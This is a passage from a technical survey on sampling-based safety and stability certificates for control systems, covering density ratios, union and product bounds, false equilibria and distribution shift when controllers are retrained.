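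A safety margin on the boundary doesn't remove the problem either. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) connects a stricter inward condition with invariance that tolerates certain small additive perturbations. That protects against errors that are small everywhere, but the error on the patch is large, even though the patch itself is small. Sampling from the circle instead of the disc would make the original patch about ten times easier to find, but it would still bound only the size of the violation set, now measured as the length of the bad arc.

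If the certificate has kinks, even a violation set of measure zero can ruin safety. Neural networks with ReLU units compute piecewise-linear functions, which have no gradient along the seams between their pieces. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the barrier b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which is nonnegative on a diamond, and the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the controller may choose any input u. Away from the two axes b has a gradient, and some u always satisfies the barrier condition. The only possible exceptions lie on the axes, which have no area, so the violation probability under a uniform distribution is zero.

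However, the input has no direct effect on x₂. At any state in the diamond with x₂ > 1/5, x₁ is at most 1, so ẋ₂ is positive and x₂ keeps rising until the trajectory leaves the diamond, whatever the controller does. By symmetry, every trajectory that starts in the diamond with x₂ < −1/5 also leaves. Together these two regions make up 64% of the diamond.

The controller fails because, near the top corner, the barrier condition requires a push to the left when the state is right of the vertical axis and a push to the right when it is left of the axis. The state ends up on the axis and slides up it through the corner at (0, 1), where no single input satisfies both requirements. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a verifier that directly checks the linear pieces meeting the boundary and the seams between them.

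### False equilibria

Proofs of convergence have a similar weakness. The violation set, where a Lyapunov function W doesn't decrease, may be small and still contain a false equilibrium, a state other than the target where the velocity is zero. W can't decrease at zero velocity, so every such state is in the set. A trajectory that settles at one never reaches the target.

Suppose the state lies in [0, 1], the target is 0, and W(x) = x². For a small η > 0, let

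ẋ = −x((x − 1/2)² − η²).

Then dW/dt = −2x²((x − 1/2)² − η²), which is negative everywhere except at the target and where x is within η of 1/2. With P uniform on [0, 1], the violation probability is 2η. The velocity is zero at 1/2 + η, negative just above it and positive just below it, so nearby states move toward it. Every trajectory that starts above 1/2 − η converges to 1/2 + η instead of 0. With η = 0.0005, the violation probability is 0.001, and 50.05% of the initial states do not converge to the target.

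The slope of this system's velocity never exceeds 1.25 in absolute value, however small η is, so a limit on steepness alone would not exclude the system. If η is exactly zero, V is the single point 1/2 and has measure zero, yet no trajectory that starts above 1/2 gets past it.

Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, study functions that fall quickly enough everywhere outside a small set. They mention random sampling as one way to find such a function. Their convergence theorem assumes that the velocity is never zero in the region of interest. They call this assumption crucial because a trajectory that starts at a false equilibrium stays there.

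In Liu and colleagues' own example, which satisfies the assumption, the violations are harmless. The state spirals toward the origin, and W is the squared distance from it. In a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0), W falls more slowly than elsewhere, and very close to the disc's centre it rises. The state keeps rotating about the origin inside the disc at a speed of at least about 1.6, so it crosses the disc in little more than 0.01 units of time. W rises at a rate of at most 0.0128, so one crossing can raise it by only about 0.0002. Liu and colleagues conclude that every trajectory still converges to the origin.

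False equilibria also occur in a widely used controller design. At every instant, the controller solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem, to choose an input based on a Lyapunov condition for reaching the target and a barrier condition for avoiding obstacles. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that this can create equilibria away from the target, some of which attract nearby trajectories. In its simple example, a point moves at whatever velocity the controller picks and must avoid one circular obstacle. The point can stop at the obstacle's edge, where it is safe but makes no further progress.

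Removing these equilibria requires changing the controller. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) identifies where all of them can lie, then modifies the quadratic program to eliminate those in the interior of the safe set and one of the types on its boundary.

### Violation sets that no trajectory reaches

The first example becomes almost entirely safe if we centre the interval I on 3/4 instead of 1/2 and leave the rest of the rule alone. Then f still sends every state outside I to 1/2, the slope of the joins is still 5/ε, and P(V) is still 0.8ε. But 1/2 now lies outside I, so a trajectory that reaches it stays there. Only trajectories that start in I can become unsafe, so the failure probability drops from 1 to at most ε. If the system always starts below 0.7 and ε is less than 0.1, no trajectory reaches V, and the failure probability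 is zero.

A violation set that no trajectory reaches can also be large. In the price model of Aminzadeh and colleagues, no trajectory from the initial set reaches 2.5. Suppose we change the rule so that any price above 2.5 jumps to 2.7, the top of the range. The certificate B(x) = max(x − 2.5, 0) then violates the decrease condition at every price between 2.5 and 2.7. Under the uniform distribution, this set has a probability of about 9%, nearly sixty times the share of the disc that the leaking patch covered. The system is as safe as before, because trajectories from the initial set still never reach these prices.

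Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, define a certificate that leaves out the unvisited states. It has the usual signs on the initial and unsafe sets, but the condition on successive states applies only along trajectories from the initial set, over a horizon of T steps. At each step B may even rise, provided the rise is less than

(1/T) · (the infimum of B on the unsafe set − the supremum of B on the initial set).

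B then rises by less than the gap between the two sets over T steps, so the state cannot become unsafe. Failures at states that no trajectory visits within the horizon do not affect this proof.

To use this fact, an engineer has to show that no trajectory from the initial states can reach the violation set V. One way is to treat V as an additional unsafe set and find a second certificate that separates it from the initial states. That requires knowing where V is, which a bound on P(V) does not reveal. In the map, for example, P(V) is 0.8ε whether I surrounds 1/2 or 3/4.

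## The sampling distribution and the states that trajectories visit

An engineer who doesn't know where V is can still bound how often trajectories visit it by comparing the sampling distribution P with the visited-state distribution μ_t, which is the distribution of x(t) when the initial state is random. If no set is much more probable under μ_t than under P, then a set with small probability under P also has small probability under μ_t.

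### From state samples to visits

The probability of visiting V at least once during steps 0 to T−1 is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in V at each step. This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound, and it holds even if the steps aren't independent. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) uses it the same way, adding up a noisy system's probabilities of reaching a set at each step.

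The density ratio C_t is the largest value of μ_t(A)/P(A) over all sets A. It is infinite if μ_t gives positive probability to a set that has none under P. Since μ_t(V) ≤ C_t · P(V),

Prob{ visit to V before step T } ≤ μ₀(V) + … + μ_{T−1}(V) ≤ ε · (C₀ + … + C_{T−1}).

The failure probability is at most the visit probability, so this is a trajectory-level guarantee. It holds with confidence 1−β because the bound on P(V) does.

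The sum in the middle is the expected number of visits, which can be much larger than the probability of at least one visit. In the price model with B(x) = x − 2.55, every state on every trajectory lies in V, so the sum is T while that probability is 1.

A density ratio can also be too large for the bound to be useful. For example, C₁ is infinite for the map that sends nearly every state to 1/2. The ratio can be too large even at step 0. In the ten-dimensional test system of Kong and colleagues, C₀ would be about 10¹³ if P were uniform and the starting state were uniform over the tiny initial set. They draw a tenth of the samples from that set, which reduces C₀ to 10.

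Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use the same ratio. They train or evaluate a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on previously recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the "concentrability coefficient" as the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the policy produces a state and action to how often the data contain them. When this coefficient is infinite, the data alone can't support consistent improvement of the policy, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers in that setting can't compute the coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on an unknown optimal policy. An engineer with a certificate knows the controller but still needs to know f to find μ_t.

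### Dynamics that preserve the sampling distribution

Suppose the dynamics preserve P, so a state drawn from P still has distribution P after one step. For example, rotating a disc preserves the uniform distribution on it. If the initial state also follows P, then μ_t = P and C_t = 1 at every step, and the bound is Tε. For steps 0 to 50, T = 51, so with ε = 10⁻⁴ the bound is 0.0051.

If the initial distribution μ₀ differs from P, C_t still never exceeds C₀. The initial states that lead to a set A after t steps have total probability P(A) under P, so they have probability at most C₀ · P(A) under μ₀. For example, if the initial state is drawn from P restricted to a region that has probability 1% under P, then C₀ = 100 and the bound is at most 100Tε.

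The bound reaches 1 at T = 1/ε, and for many systems the probability of visiting V does tend to 1 as T grows. This happens when P(V) is positive and the system is ergodic, meaning that every invariant set has probability 0 or 1 under P. The states whose trajectories never visit V form an invariant set, because the rest of such a trajectory also avoids V. This set contains no point of V, so its probability is below 1 and must be 0, which means that almost every trajectory visits V, however small P(V) is.

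Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every trajectory starting in V returns to V infinitely often, even without ergodicity. In the ergodic case, Kac's lemma gives a mean return time of exactly 1/P(V) steps, because a long trajectory spends a share P(V) of its steps in V. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, the average gap between visits is 100 seconds if P(V) = 10⁻⁴ and about 116 days if P(V) = 10⁻⁹. These are averages, and visits may come in bursts with long gaps between them.

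When f preserves P, the average of B(f(x)) under P equals the average of B(x), provided the average is finite. B therefore can't fall on a set of positive probability without rising on another. A Lyapunov function must fall everywhere except at the target, so its violation probability is positive unless P puts all its weight there. Systems that converge to a target don't preserve a distribution spread over a region, which excludes most stabilising controllers from this case.

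Without ergodicity, some trajectories may never visit V. For example, suppose the state in the leaking disc from the previous section only rotates, with no outward motion, and V is the patch with r above 0.95. Only trajectories that start in the outer ring, where r is above 0.95, visit V. This ring covers 9.75% of the disc, while V covers 0.16%.

In continuous time, integrating μ_t(V) over time gives the expected time spent in V, not the probability of entering it. In this example, the expected time over one full turn of the disc is about 0.00975, a tenth of the visit probability of 0.0975, because each crossing lasts 0.1 units of time. Bounding the probability of a visit from the expected time therefore requires a lower limit on how long visits last, which a fast-moving system may not have. An expected time of exactly zero is more informative, and *Safe Navigation using Density Functions*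 (2023) uses it to show that trajectories from almost all initial states avoid an unsafe set.

### Dynamics that compress the state space

When a controller drives many states toward a target, μ_t concentrates in a shrinking region and C_t grows. For a smooth, invertible f, the density at f(x) after a step equals the density at x before the step, divided by the factor by which f scales volume near x. If f shrinks every area by 10%, and the initial distribution and P are both uniform on the starting region, the density grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step and C_t = (1/0.9)^t.

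From t = 0 to 50, these ratios add up to about 1,931. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 0.19 at step 50 and passes 1 at step 66. For dynamics that preserve P, the bound at step 50 is 0.005, nearly forty times smaller. To reduce the bound for steps 0 to 50 to 1%, the engineer would need ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and every 22 further steps would require an ε about ten times smaller.

The bound of 0.19 can be exact. Suppose P is uniform on the unit disc and each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by √0.9. Let V be the ring where r² lies between 0.0010 and 0.0011, which covers one ten-thousandth of the disc. Each step multiplies r² by 0.9, so a trajectory can be in the ring only once. The probability that a trajectory visits V is therefore the sum of the probabilities that it is in V at each step, which is 19% by step 50 and about 90% by step 65.

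If V is instead a small disc of the same area at the centre, trajectories that enter it stay there. The sum counts them again at every step, and only 1.9% of trajectories visit V by step 50. The bound is the same for both sets because it depends only on their area.

The density ratios depend on the number of state variables, even though the scenario theorem doesn't, because shortening distances by a given percentage shrinks volumes more in higher dimensions. If each step of a ten-dimensional system shortens all distances by 5%, volumes shrink by about 40% per step, and with ε = 10⁻⁴ the bound passes 1 at step 17.

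### Sampling at a random time

An engineer who can run the system, or a simulation of it, can choose P to suit the dynamics. For each sample, draw an initial state from the real initial distribution, draw a time t uniformly from 0, …, T−1, run the system for t steps and keep x(t). The resulting distribution is the average of the visited-state distributions,

P = (μ₀ + … + μ_{T−1}) / T.

Then μ₀(V) + … + μ_{T−1}(V) equals T · P(V), and the visit probability is at most Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴, it is at most 1%. The calculation doesn't use the density ratios, so the result holds however strongly the dynamics compress the state space.

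P(V) is also a lower limit on the visit probability, because the average of μ_t(V) over the steps can't exceed the chance of at least one visit. If P(V) is exactly 10⁻⁴ and T = 100, the visit probability lies between 0.01% and 1%. It is near the lower end if the trajectories that visit V spend all their steps there, and near the upper end if they each spend only one step there.

The method takes many simulation steps because each run supplies only one sample. For a certificate with ten coefficients and β = 10⁻⁹, the simple formula from the first section requires about 614,000 runs for ε = 10⁻⁴. Each run averages about 50 steps, including the extra one needed to check the decrease condition, so the total is about 31 million steps. The guarantee covers only the first T steps, since P contains no information about later ones.

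Some methods bound the average frequency of violations directly, which leads to the same factor of T. *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2024) uses a controller that plans a few steps ahead and enforces a barrier condition on the first step for a set of sampled disturbances. Its theorem bounds the expected share of time steps with a safety violation by ε.

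The experiment simulated four drones swapping positions, with ε = 0.1, 59 sampled disturbance sequences at each step and 90 steps per run. With these values, the theorem allows an average of nine unsafe steps per run, so it puts no useful limit on the chance that a run contains at least one. To bound that chance by 1%, ε would have to be 0.01/90, and the sample-size formula would require 53,999 disturbance sequences at every step.

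### Why one long run is not many samples

The scenario bound requires N independent draws because it relies on the chance of missing V being below (1−ε)^N. In a deterministic system the initial state determines the whole run, so recording every state of a million-step run still yields only one random draw.

On the rotating disc without outward motion, treating states from one trajectory as independent samples can produce a false bound. Suppose an engineer draws one initial state uniformly and records 20,713 states along its trajectory. Each recorded state, considered alone, is uniformly distributed. But with probability 0.9025, the trajectory starts inside r = 0.95 and never visits the patch. The engineer then finds no violations and reports P(V) ≤ 0.001 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, although P(V) is about 0.00155. If the 20,713 states were independent, the probability that they all missed the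 patch would be only about 10⁻¹⁴.

In the price model, later samples add almost no information because they depend on earlier ones. After 20 steps every price is within about 0.023 of 2.5, so a longer run keeps sampling almost the same state.

Keeping one randomly timed state per run restores independence. Another option is to treat each run as one sample, however the states within it depend on one another. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes this approach for disturbances, where each scenario is a whole disturbance sequence over the planning horizon. Do Nascimento and colleagues likewise allow disturbances within a sequence to depend on one another but require the sequences to be independent.

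None of this affects the union bound. The samples must be independent of one another, but the states along the trajectory that the engineer wants to certify need not be.

### Why ε lapses when the controller changes

For a controlled system, f combines the physical dynamics with the controller, so retraining the controller changes f. This changes the violation set V, because the decrease condition compares B(x) with B(f(x)), and it changes μ_t, because trajectories visit different states. The old ε bounds only the probability of the old violation set under the old sampling distribution. If V is instead defined as the set of states where no available input satisfies the condition, retraining does not change V, but the new controller may still steer more trajectories into it.

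Using the certificate as a safety filter also changes which states trajectories visit. A filter lets the original controller act until the certificate indicates danger and then substitutes a different action. Data collected without the filter don't represent the states that trajectories reach after it intervenes.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the new controller rarely acts differently from the old one. Let D be the set of states where the two controllers choose different actions, and let P be the random-time distribution under the old controller. From the same initial state, both systems follow the same trajectory until it reaches D. If the new system becomes unsafe within T steps, the old trajectory must have visited V or D, and the probability of such a visit is at most T · (P(V) + P(D)). With T = 100 and P(V) = P(D) = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 2%. If the filter intervenes at 1% of states,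 so that P(D) = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1.

A similar calculation was central to early work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions. The training data come from states the expert visits, but once the program acts on its own, its mistakes affect which states it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

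Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at a random time along the expert's trajectory. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so the chance of a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar states and err at every remaining step, which adds at most T to the loss. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴, this bound is one mistake per run, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples where the loss does grow quadratically. A safety proof fails at the first visit to V, so only the factor Tε matters for the proof.

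Their remedy, DAgger, repeatedly runs the learner, collects the expert's action at each state the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data so far. The training states then come to resemble those the learner visits. The excess loss grows as uTε, apart from a constant, where u is the most a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

The argument about the first mistake fails when actions are continuous, because a learner almost never matches the expert's action exactly. Similarly, retraining a neural controller usually changes its action slightly almost everywhere, so D covers nearly the whole state space. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast. It proves that when a smooth, deterministic imitator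 controls such a system, its error can still exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

In their construction, a learner can't tell from the expert's data which of two possible systems it is in, and a policy that copies the expert well in one system destabilises the other. Simple imitation does work if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out. This condition resembles requiring a moderate density ratio, since the data then cover the states that the learner reaches after small errors.

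### Margins for a changing controller

Several groups have studied this problem for certified controllers. In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), the controller uses a learned model of the dynamics. Conformal prediction bounds the model's error along most trajectories, and the barrier condition includes this bound as a safety margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that this design is circular. The margin determines the controller, which determines the trajectories, and the error along those trajectories determines how large the margin needs to be.

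In their simplest example, the filter makes a safe system unsafe. The state x is safe when x ≥ 0, and its initial value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, but the learned model is ẋ = u, which has the wrong sign for the effect of the control. During data collection the controller always applies u = −0.3, so x rises and every trajectory is safe. Over two units of time, the model's error stays below about 1.34 on 90% of trajectories.

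With that margin and a barrier decay rate of 0.5, the filter applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, because the model predicts that a positive input raises x. A positive input actually lowers x, and every trajectory leaves the safe set within about 0.63 units of time. The model's error exceeds 1.34 on all of them. The original 90% was correct for the trajectories used to calculate it.

To keep the guarantee valid, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in rounds and enlarge the margin by β_T times the largest change in the controller's action. β_T bounds how much a change in action can increase the model's error over the horizon. It is derived from bounds on how steeply the dynamics, the model and the controller can vary, and it grows exponentially with the horizon, so the margin can become very conservative over long runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*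 (2025) uses the same type of correction for a robot that plans its path among other agents, which may react to the robot's new behaviour and shift the data further. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous" shift because it originates in the system's own controller.

In a test in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the target was for the model's error to stay within the margin on at least 90% of trajectories. A margin computed once, before the controller changed, achieved 66.8%, one recomputed each round without the correction achieved 87.2%, and the corrected margin achieved 99.8%. All three controllers avoided every obstacle in every run, so losing the statistical guarantee didn't make this system unsafe.

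For controllers that choose actions at random, an engineer can instead limit how much the action probabilities change. If the new controller is at most 1.01 times as likely as the old one to choose any given action in any state, and the physical dynamics stay the same, then the probability of any set under μ_t grows by at most a factor of 1.01^t. Over 100 steps, a 1% bound on the chance of visiting a fixed set V rises to at most about 2.7%. For a deterministic controller, this ratio is infinite wherever the action changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calibrates a limit of this kind on data from a safe policy, so that the guarantee applies to the policy the method selects. The limit may still need recalibration if the system begins to face different situations.

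Collecting new data under the final controller makes such a correction unnecessary. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, do this after their filter changes the distribution of states. Their simulated car must overtake another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. A learned value function estimates how safe the car will be if a learned backup policy takes over, and the filter switches to that policy when the estimate is too low.

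They calibrate the switching threshold on one random state from each of 10,000 trajectories, but they generated these trajectories using a filter with a different threshold. The calibration assumes that the states encountered in use resemble those in the calibration set, and they acknowledge that the new threshold may violate this assumption. In 50 trials per condition, the car broke a safety rule in 46% of runs without a filter, 22% with the worst of five filters and 2% with the best. They attribute part of the worst filter's failures to its cautious threshold, which activates the backup policy in states that were rare in its training, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. That filter has the most cautious threshold because its value function overestimated safety the most, so poor training could also explain the failures.

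They then fix the switching rule and test it on new whole trajectories. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes the same approach, with simulations run under the learned policy or safety filter itself. The controller also has to stay fixed after testing. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) builds barrier certificates from sampled trajectories and assumes that trajectories in training represent those in deployment under the same policy. It then uses the certificates to select states for further training. This produces a new policy, so the bound has to come from new trajectories.

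## From one-step guarantees to many steps

Engineers need density ratios because a bound on P(V) is an average over states, and trajectories may visit the states where the certificate is violated more often than others. They don't need density ratios if a noisy system has only a small chance of becoming unsafe on the next step, whatever state it is in. An engineer can then multiply the one-step bounds on the probability of staying safe, whichever states the trajectories visit.

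Let S be a set of safe states, and let p(x) be the probability that the system leaves S on the next step from state x. A state-uniform bound requires p(x) ≤ ε at every x in S. An average bound requires only that the mean of p(x) is at most ε when x is drawn from the distribution P. In a deterministic system, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so a state-uniform bound with ε below 1 makes S invariant, while an average bound only limits the P-measure of the states that leave S to at most ε.

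### Almost-invariant sets

Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, use an average bound for deterministic systems whose f is unknown. With P uniform on a region X where the state must stay, they call a set Z ε almost-invariant if

P({x ∈ Z : f(x) ∉ Z}) ≤ ε.

Every trajectory can still leave an almost-invariant set. Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1 and each step moves the state to the right by 0.0009. Only states above 0.9991 leave on the next step, so the interval is 0.001 almost-invariant, but every trajectory has left by step 1,112.

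Wang and Jungers find almost-invariant sets by simulation. Let O_k be the set of states whose trajectories stay in X for at least k steps. A state in O_k leaves the set on the next step exactly when its trajectory first leaves X at step k+1. They draw N initial states, run the system from each, and choose the first k for which no sampled trajectory first leaves X at step k+1. They prove that O_k is then ε almost-invariant with confidence at least 1 − (1−ε)^N/ε.

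The division by ε accounts for the choice of k. States that leave at different steps form disjoint sets, so at most 1/ε of these sets can have probability ε or more. For each such set, the probability that all N samples miss it is at most (1−ε)^N. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the method needs 9,899 samples.

An improved theorem in the same paper gives a stronger guarantee with only 2,995 samples. Let L be the last step at which any sampled trajectory leaves X. With 95% confidence, the states in O_L that ever leave X have a total probability of at most 0.001. If the initial state is uniformly distributed on O_L, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.001/P(O_L), however long the system runs. In the example of the moving state, L would be close to 1,111 and O_L would be almost empty, so the method would correctly find almost no safe states.

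This result depends on watching each trajectory until it leaves X or clearly settles. No finite run can show that a trajectory never leaves, so Wang and Jungers stop a run once it is long and the state stays close to its earlier path. If they stop too early, they may miss a later exit, and the 95% confidence doesn't cover that error. In one of their examples, they repeated the sampling 1,000 times and got values of L from 25 to 76.

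### One-step invariance from single transitions

A cheaper method observes only one step from each sampled state. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, again take P to be uniform on the safe region X. They look for a set S inside X, with P(S) > 0, such that

P( f(x) ∈ S | x ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − α/P(S).

Here S is the set of states where a barrier function with m coefficients is nonnegative. If the system has a control input, the condition is that some available input keeps the next state in S. The measure of the violating states in X is at most α, so their share of S is at most α/P(S). A linear program finds the coefficients, and the guarantee holds with confidence 1−β if the solution satisfies the sampled conditions with no slack. The simple formula in the first section gives the required number of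 samples, with α in place of ε and d = m + 1.

They tested the method on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable example, using a polynomial with 91 coefficients and β = 10⁻²⁰. With α = 0.01, the formula requires 27,611 samples. The resulting set covers 53.5% of the safe region, and at least 98.1% of its states stay in the set for one more step. Raising α to 0.3 reduces the requirement to 921 samples and enlarges the set to 66.5% of the region, but the guaranteed share falls to 54.9%.

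In a separate simulation of a million random states in the safe region, 59.1% stayed in the region for 500 steps. The set with α = 0.3 is larger than the group that stayed, so at least a ninth of its states must eventually leave the safe region. The set with α = 0.01 lies inside that group, so the simulation supports its safety over 500 steps. The one-step figure of 98.1% does not. Even if it were valid to multiply that figure over 500 steps, the result would be below 0.0001.

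Wu and colleagues don't state a probability of safety for more than one step. They call P "a fixed reference measure" and distinguish it from the distribution of the actual state. They propose applying the guarantee recursively, as a monitor, whenever the system is in S.

Wu and colleagues defend this kind of use in their paper on noisy black-box systems, arguing that a state's safety depends on its location, not on how often the system visits it. That is true of each state, but the probability that the system is currently in an unsafe state still depends on how often it visits unsafe states.

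### The product bound

Let the system follow x(t+1) = f(x(t), d(t)), where the disturbances d(0), d(1), … are independent and have the same distribution. If p(x) ≤ ε at every x in S, then a system that starts anywhere in S stays in S for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)^k.

To prove this, let q_t be the probability that the system stays in S through step t, and let ν_t be the distribution of the current state among runs that have done so. The next disturbance is independent of the past, so a run in state x leaves S at the next step with probability p(x). The fraction of these runs that leave is therefore the average of p(x) under ν_t, which is at most ε because p(x) ≤ ε everywhere on S. Hence q_{t+1} ≥ (1−ε) · q_t. Since q_0 = 1, applying this inequality k times gives q_k ≥ (1−ε)^k.

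With ε = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the lower bound on the probability of staying in S for all k steps is (1 − ε)^k ≈ 0.37. Adding up the one-step probabilities instead gives a failure bound of 1, which is useless. The product bound is exact if every state in S has the same probability ε of leaving. To guarantee a 99% probability of staying in S for 1,000 steps, the engineer needs ε of about 10⁻⁵.

For some systems, the probability of staying safe falls to zero as the horizon grows. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) study linear systems with additive noise. They note that if the noise is unbounded, the trajectory eventually leaves the safe set with probability one. For such systems, they fix a horizon T and bound the probability that the trajectory leaves the set at any time up to T.

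The proof fails if ε bounds only the average of p(x) under P, because the runs still in S follow the distribution ν_t, not P. The average of p(x) under ν_t can be as high as 1. For the earlier map that sends nearly every state to 1/2, let S be the interval [0, 1) and ε = 0.001. The average of p(x) under P is 0.0008, so the product formula would give a probability of about 0.998 of staying in S for two steps. The true probability is at most 0.001, because after one step nearly every run is at 1/2, where p(x) = 1.

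The product formula can fail even if the dynamics never concentrate the states. Suppose the state starts from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and moves right by 0.0009 per step. The average of p(x) is 0.0009, so the formula predicts that 41% of trajectories remain after 1,000 steps, but only 10% do. Each step removes the same number of trajectories from a shrinking group, so the fraction of remaining trajectories that leave per step rises from 0.09% at the first step to about 0.9% at the thousandth. The union bound with density ratios doesn't require this fraction to stay constant, and it correctly gives 90% as the share that leave within 1,000 steps.

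### Sampling states and disturbances together

Wu and colleagues' one-step guarantee for noisy black-box systems also bounds an average. Let p(x) be the probability that a random disturbance breaks the decrease condition at x. Their bound on random pairs of states and disturbances means that the average of p(x) under P is at most some ε. By Markov's inequality, the argument used earlier to split this bound into α₁ and α₂, the share of states with p(x) above any level a is at most ε/a. Setting a = √ε makes this share at most √ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁴, at most 1% of states have a violation probability above 1%.

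The inequality doesn't limit how high the violation probability can be in the exceptional states. If 0.01% of the states violate the condition with probability 1 and the others never do, the average is still 10⁻⁴. Every trajectory may pass through those few states, as in the deterministic examples.

Even this limited guarantee requires a lot of data. For a certificate with ten coefficients and β = 10⁻⁹, their formula requires about 634,000 transitions to get both percentages down to 1%, and a hundred times as many to get both down to 0.1%. They also prove a version based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. This version covers some neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their parameters. For the same ten-coefficient certificate, it requires about 8.2 million transitions.

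With a simulator, an engineer can return to the same state and draw many disturbances there. Wu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this design. The theorem has two constants that the engineer can set between 0 and 1. With both set to 0.9, the same guarantee requires only 7,833 states but 12,040 disturbances at each one, or about 94 million transitions in total.

Most of that sample requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sample averages, which they acknowledge is conservative here. A direct calculation needs far fewer disturbances. With the same constants, Markov's inequality implies that at 99% or more of the states, all M disturbances satisfy the condition with probability at least 0.19. At a state with p(x) above 0.01, this probability would be below 0.99^M, which is less than 0.19 once M reaches 166. So 166 disturbances per state, or about 1.3 million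 transitions in total, are enough, though the guarantee still does not cover every state.

Combining bounds over two random quantities can also fail if both bounds use the same samples. Wu and colleagues correct a similar two-part theorem about states and times from an earlier paper by a different group. Its proof applied the scenario theorem once for the states and once for the times, but the guarantee was invalid because both parts used the same sampled times.

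### Sampling only the disturbances

If f is known, an engineer can avoid averaging over states by sampling the disturbances alone. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, do this with a function h that is positive on the certified set. They draw M disturbances d₁, …, d_M and require

- h(x) ≤ 0 at every state outside the safe region that the system could reach in one step,
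- h(f(x, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(x) at every x in the safe region and for every sampled dⱼ,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The certified set S contains the safe states where h(x) > 0.

The function h is linear in its m coefficients. For any one disturbance, the largest amount by which the second inequality fails at any safe state is therefore a maximum of linear functions of the coefficients. This maximum is convex, so the scenario theorem applies. A disturbance counts as a violation if it breaks the inequality at even one safe state. If M satisfies the same sample-size formula with d = m, then with confidence 1−β, the total probability of such disturbances is at most ε.

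Every other disturbance keeps every state of S inside S, since h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) > 0. So p(x) ≤ ε at every x in S, which is the state-uniform bound the product argument requires. By their theorem, with confidence at least 1−β, if S is nonempty, the system stays in S for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)^k from every initial state in S. The confidence doesn't fall as k grows, because a single draw of the data determines both S and the harmful disturbances.

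Their proof has a small gap. It multiplies probabilities conditioned only on the current state being in S, but the product requires conditioning on all the earlier states being in S too. The argument with ν_t above fills the gap and gives the same bound.

In the paper's first example, the state has two variables and the safe region is the unit disc. For a fourth-degree polynomial (15 coefficients), ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 4,382 sampled disturbances. The certified set covers 64.5% of the disc, and from any state in it the system stays in the set for five steps with probability at least 0.95. A search for a set that is safe under every possible disturbance failed with polynomials of degree 4 and 6, and with degree 8 it found a set covering 45.4% of the disc.

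Long horizons require much more computation. With ε = 0.01, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.00004. Raising it to 0.99 would take about 4.4 million disturbances, each of which adds a constraint that must hold at every safe state. The example with 4,382 disturbances already took nearly eight minutes.

The requirement can also be too strict. For a model of a jet engine, Wu and colleagues found no nonempty set S for any ε up to 0.99. They therefore imposed the barrier condition on the average over the sampled disturbances instead. This worked for the jet engine, but the guarantee is different. For each state chosen in advance, a one-step bound holds with confidence 1−β.

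That isn't enough for the product bound, because the states where the one-step bound is wrong may differ from one data set to another. Once the engineer has drawn the data, the one-step bound may be wrong at some states, and the trajectory may visit them. The paper acknowledges that its result doesn't extend directly to several steps.

### Bounds on the frequency of violations

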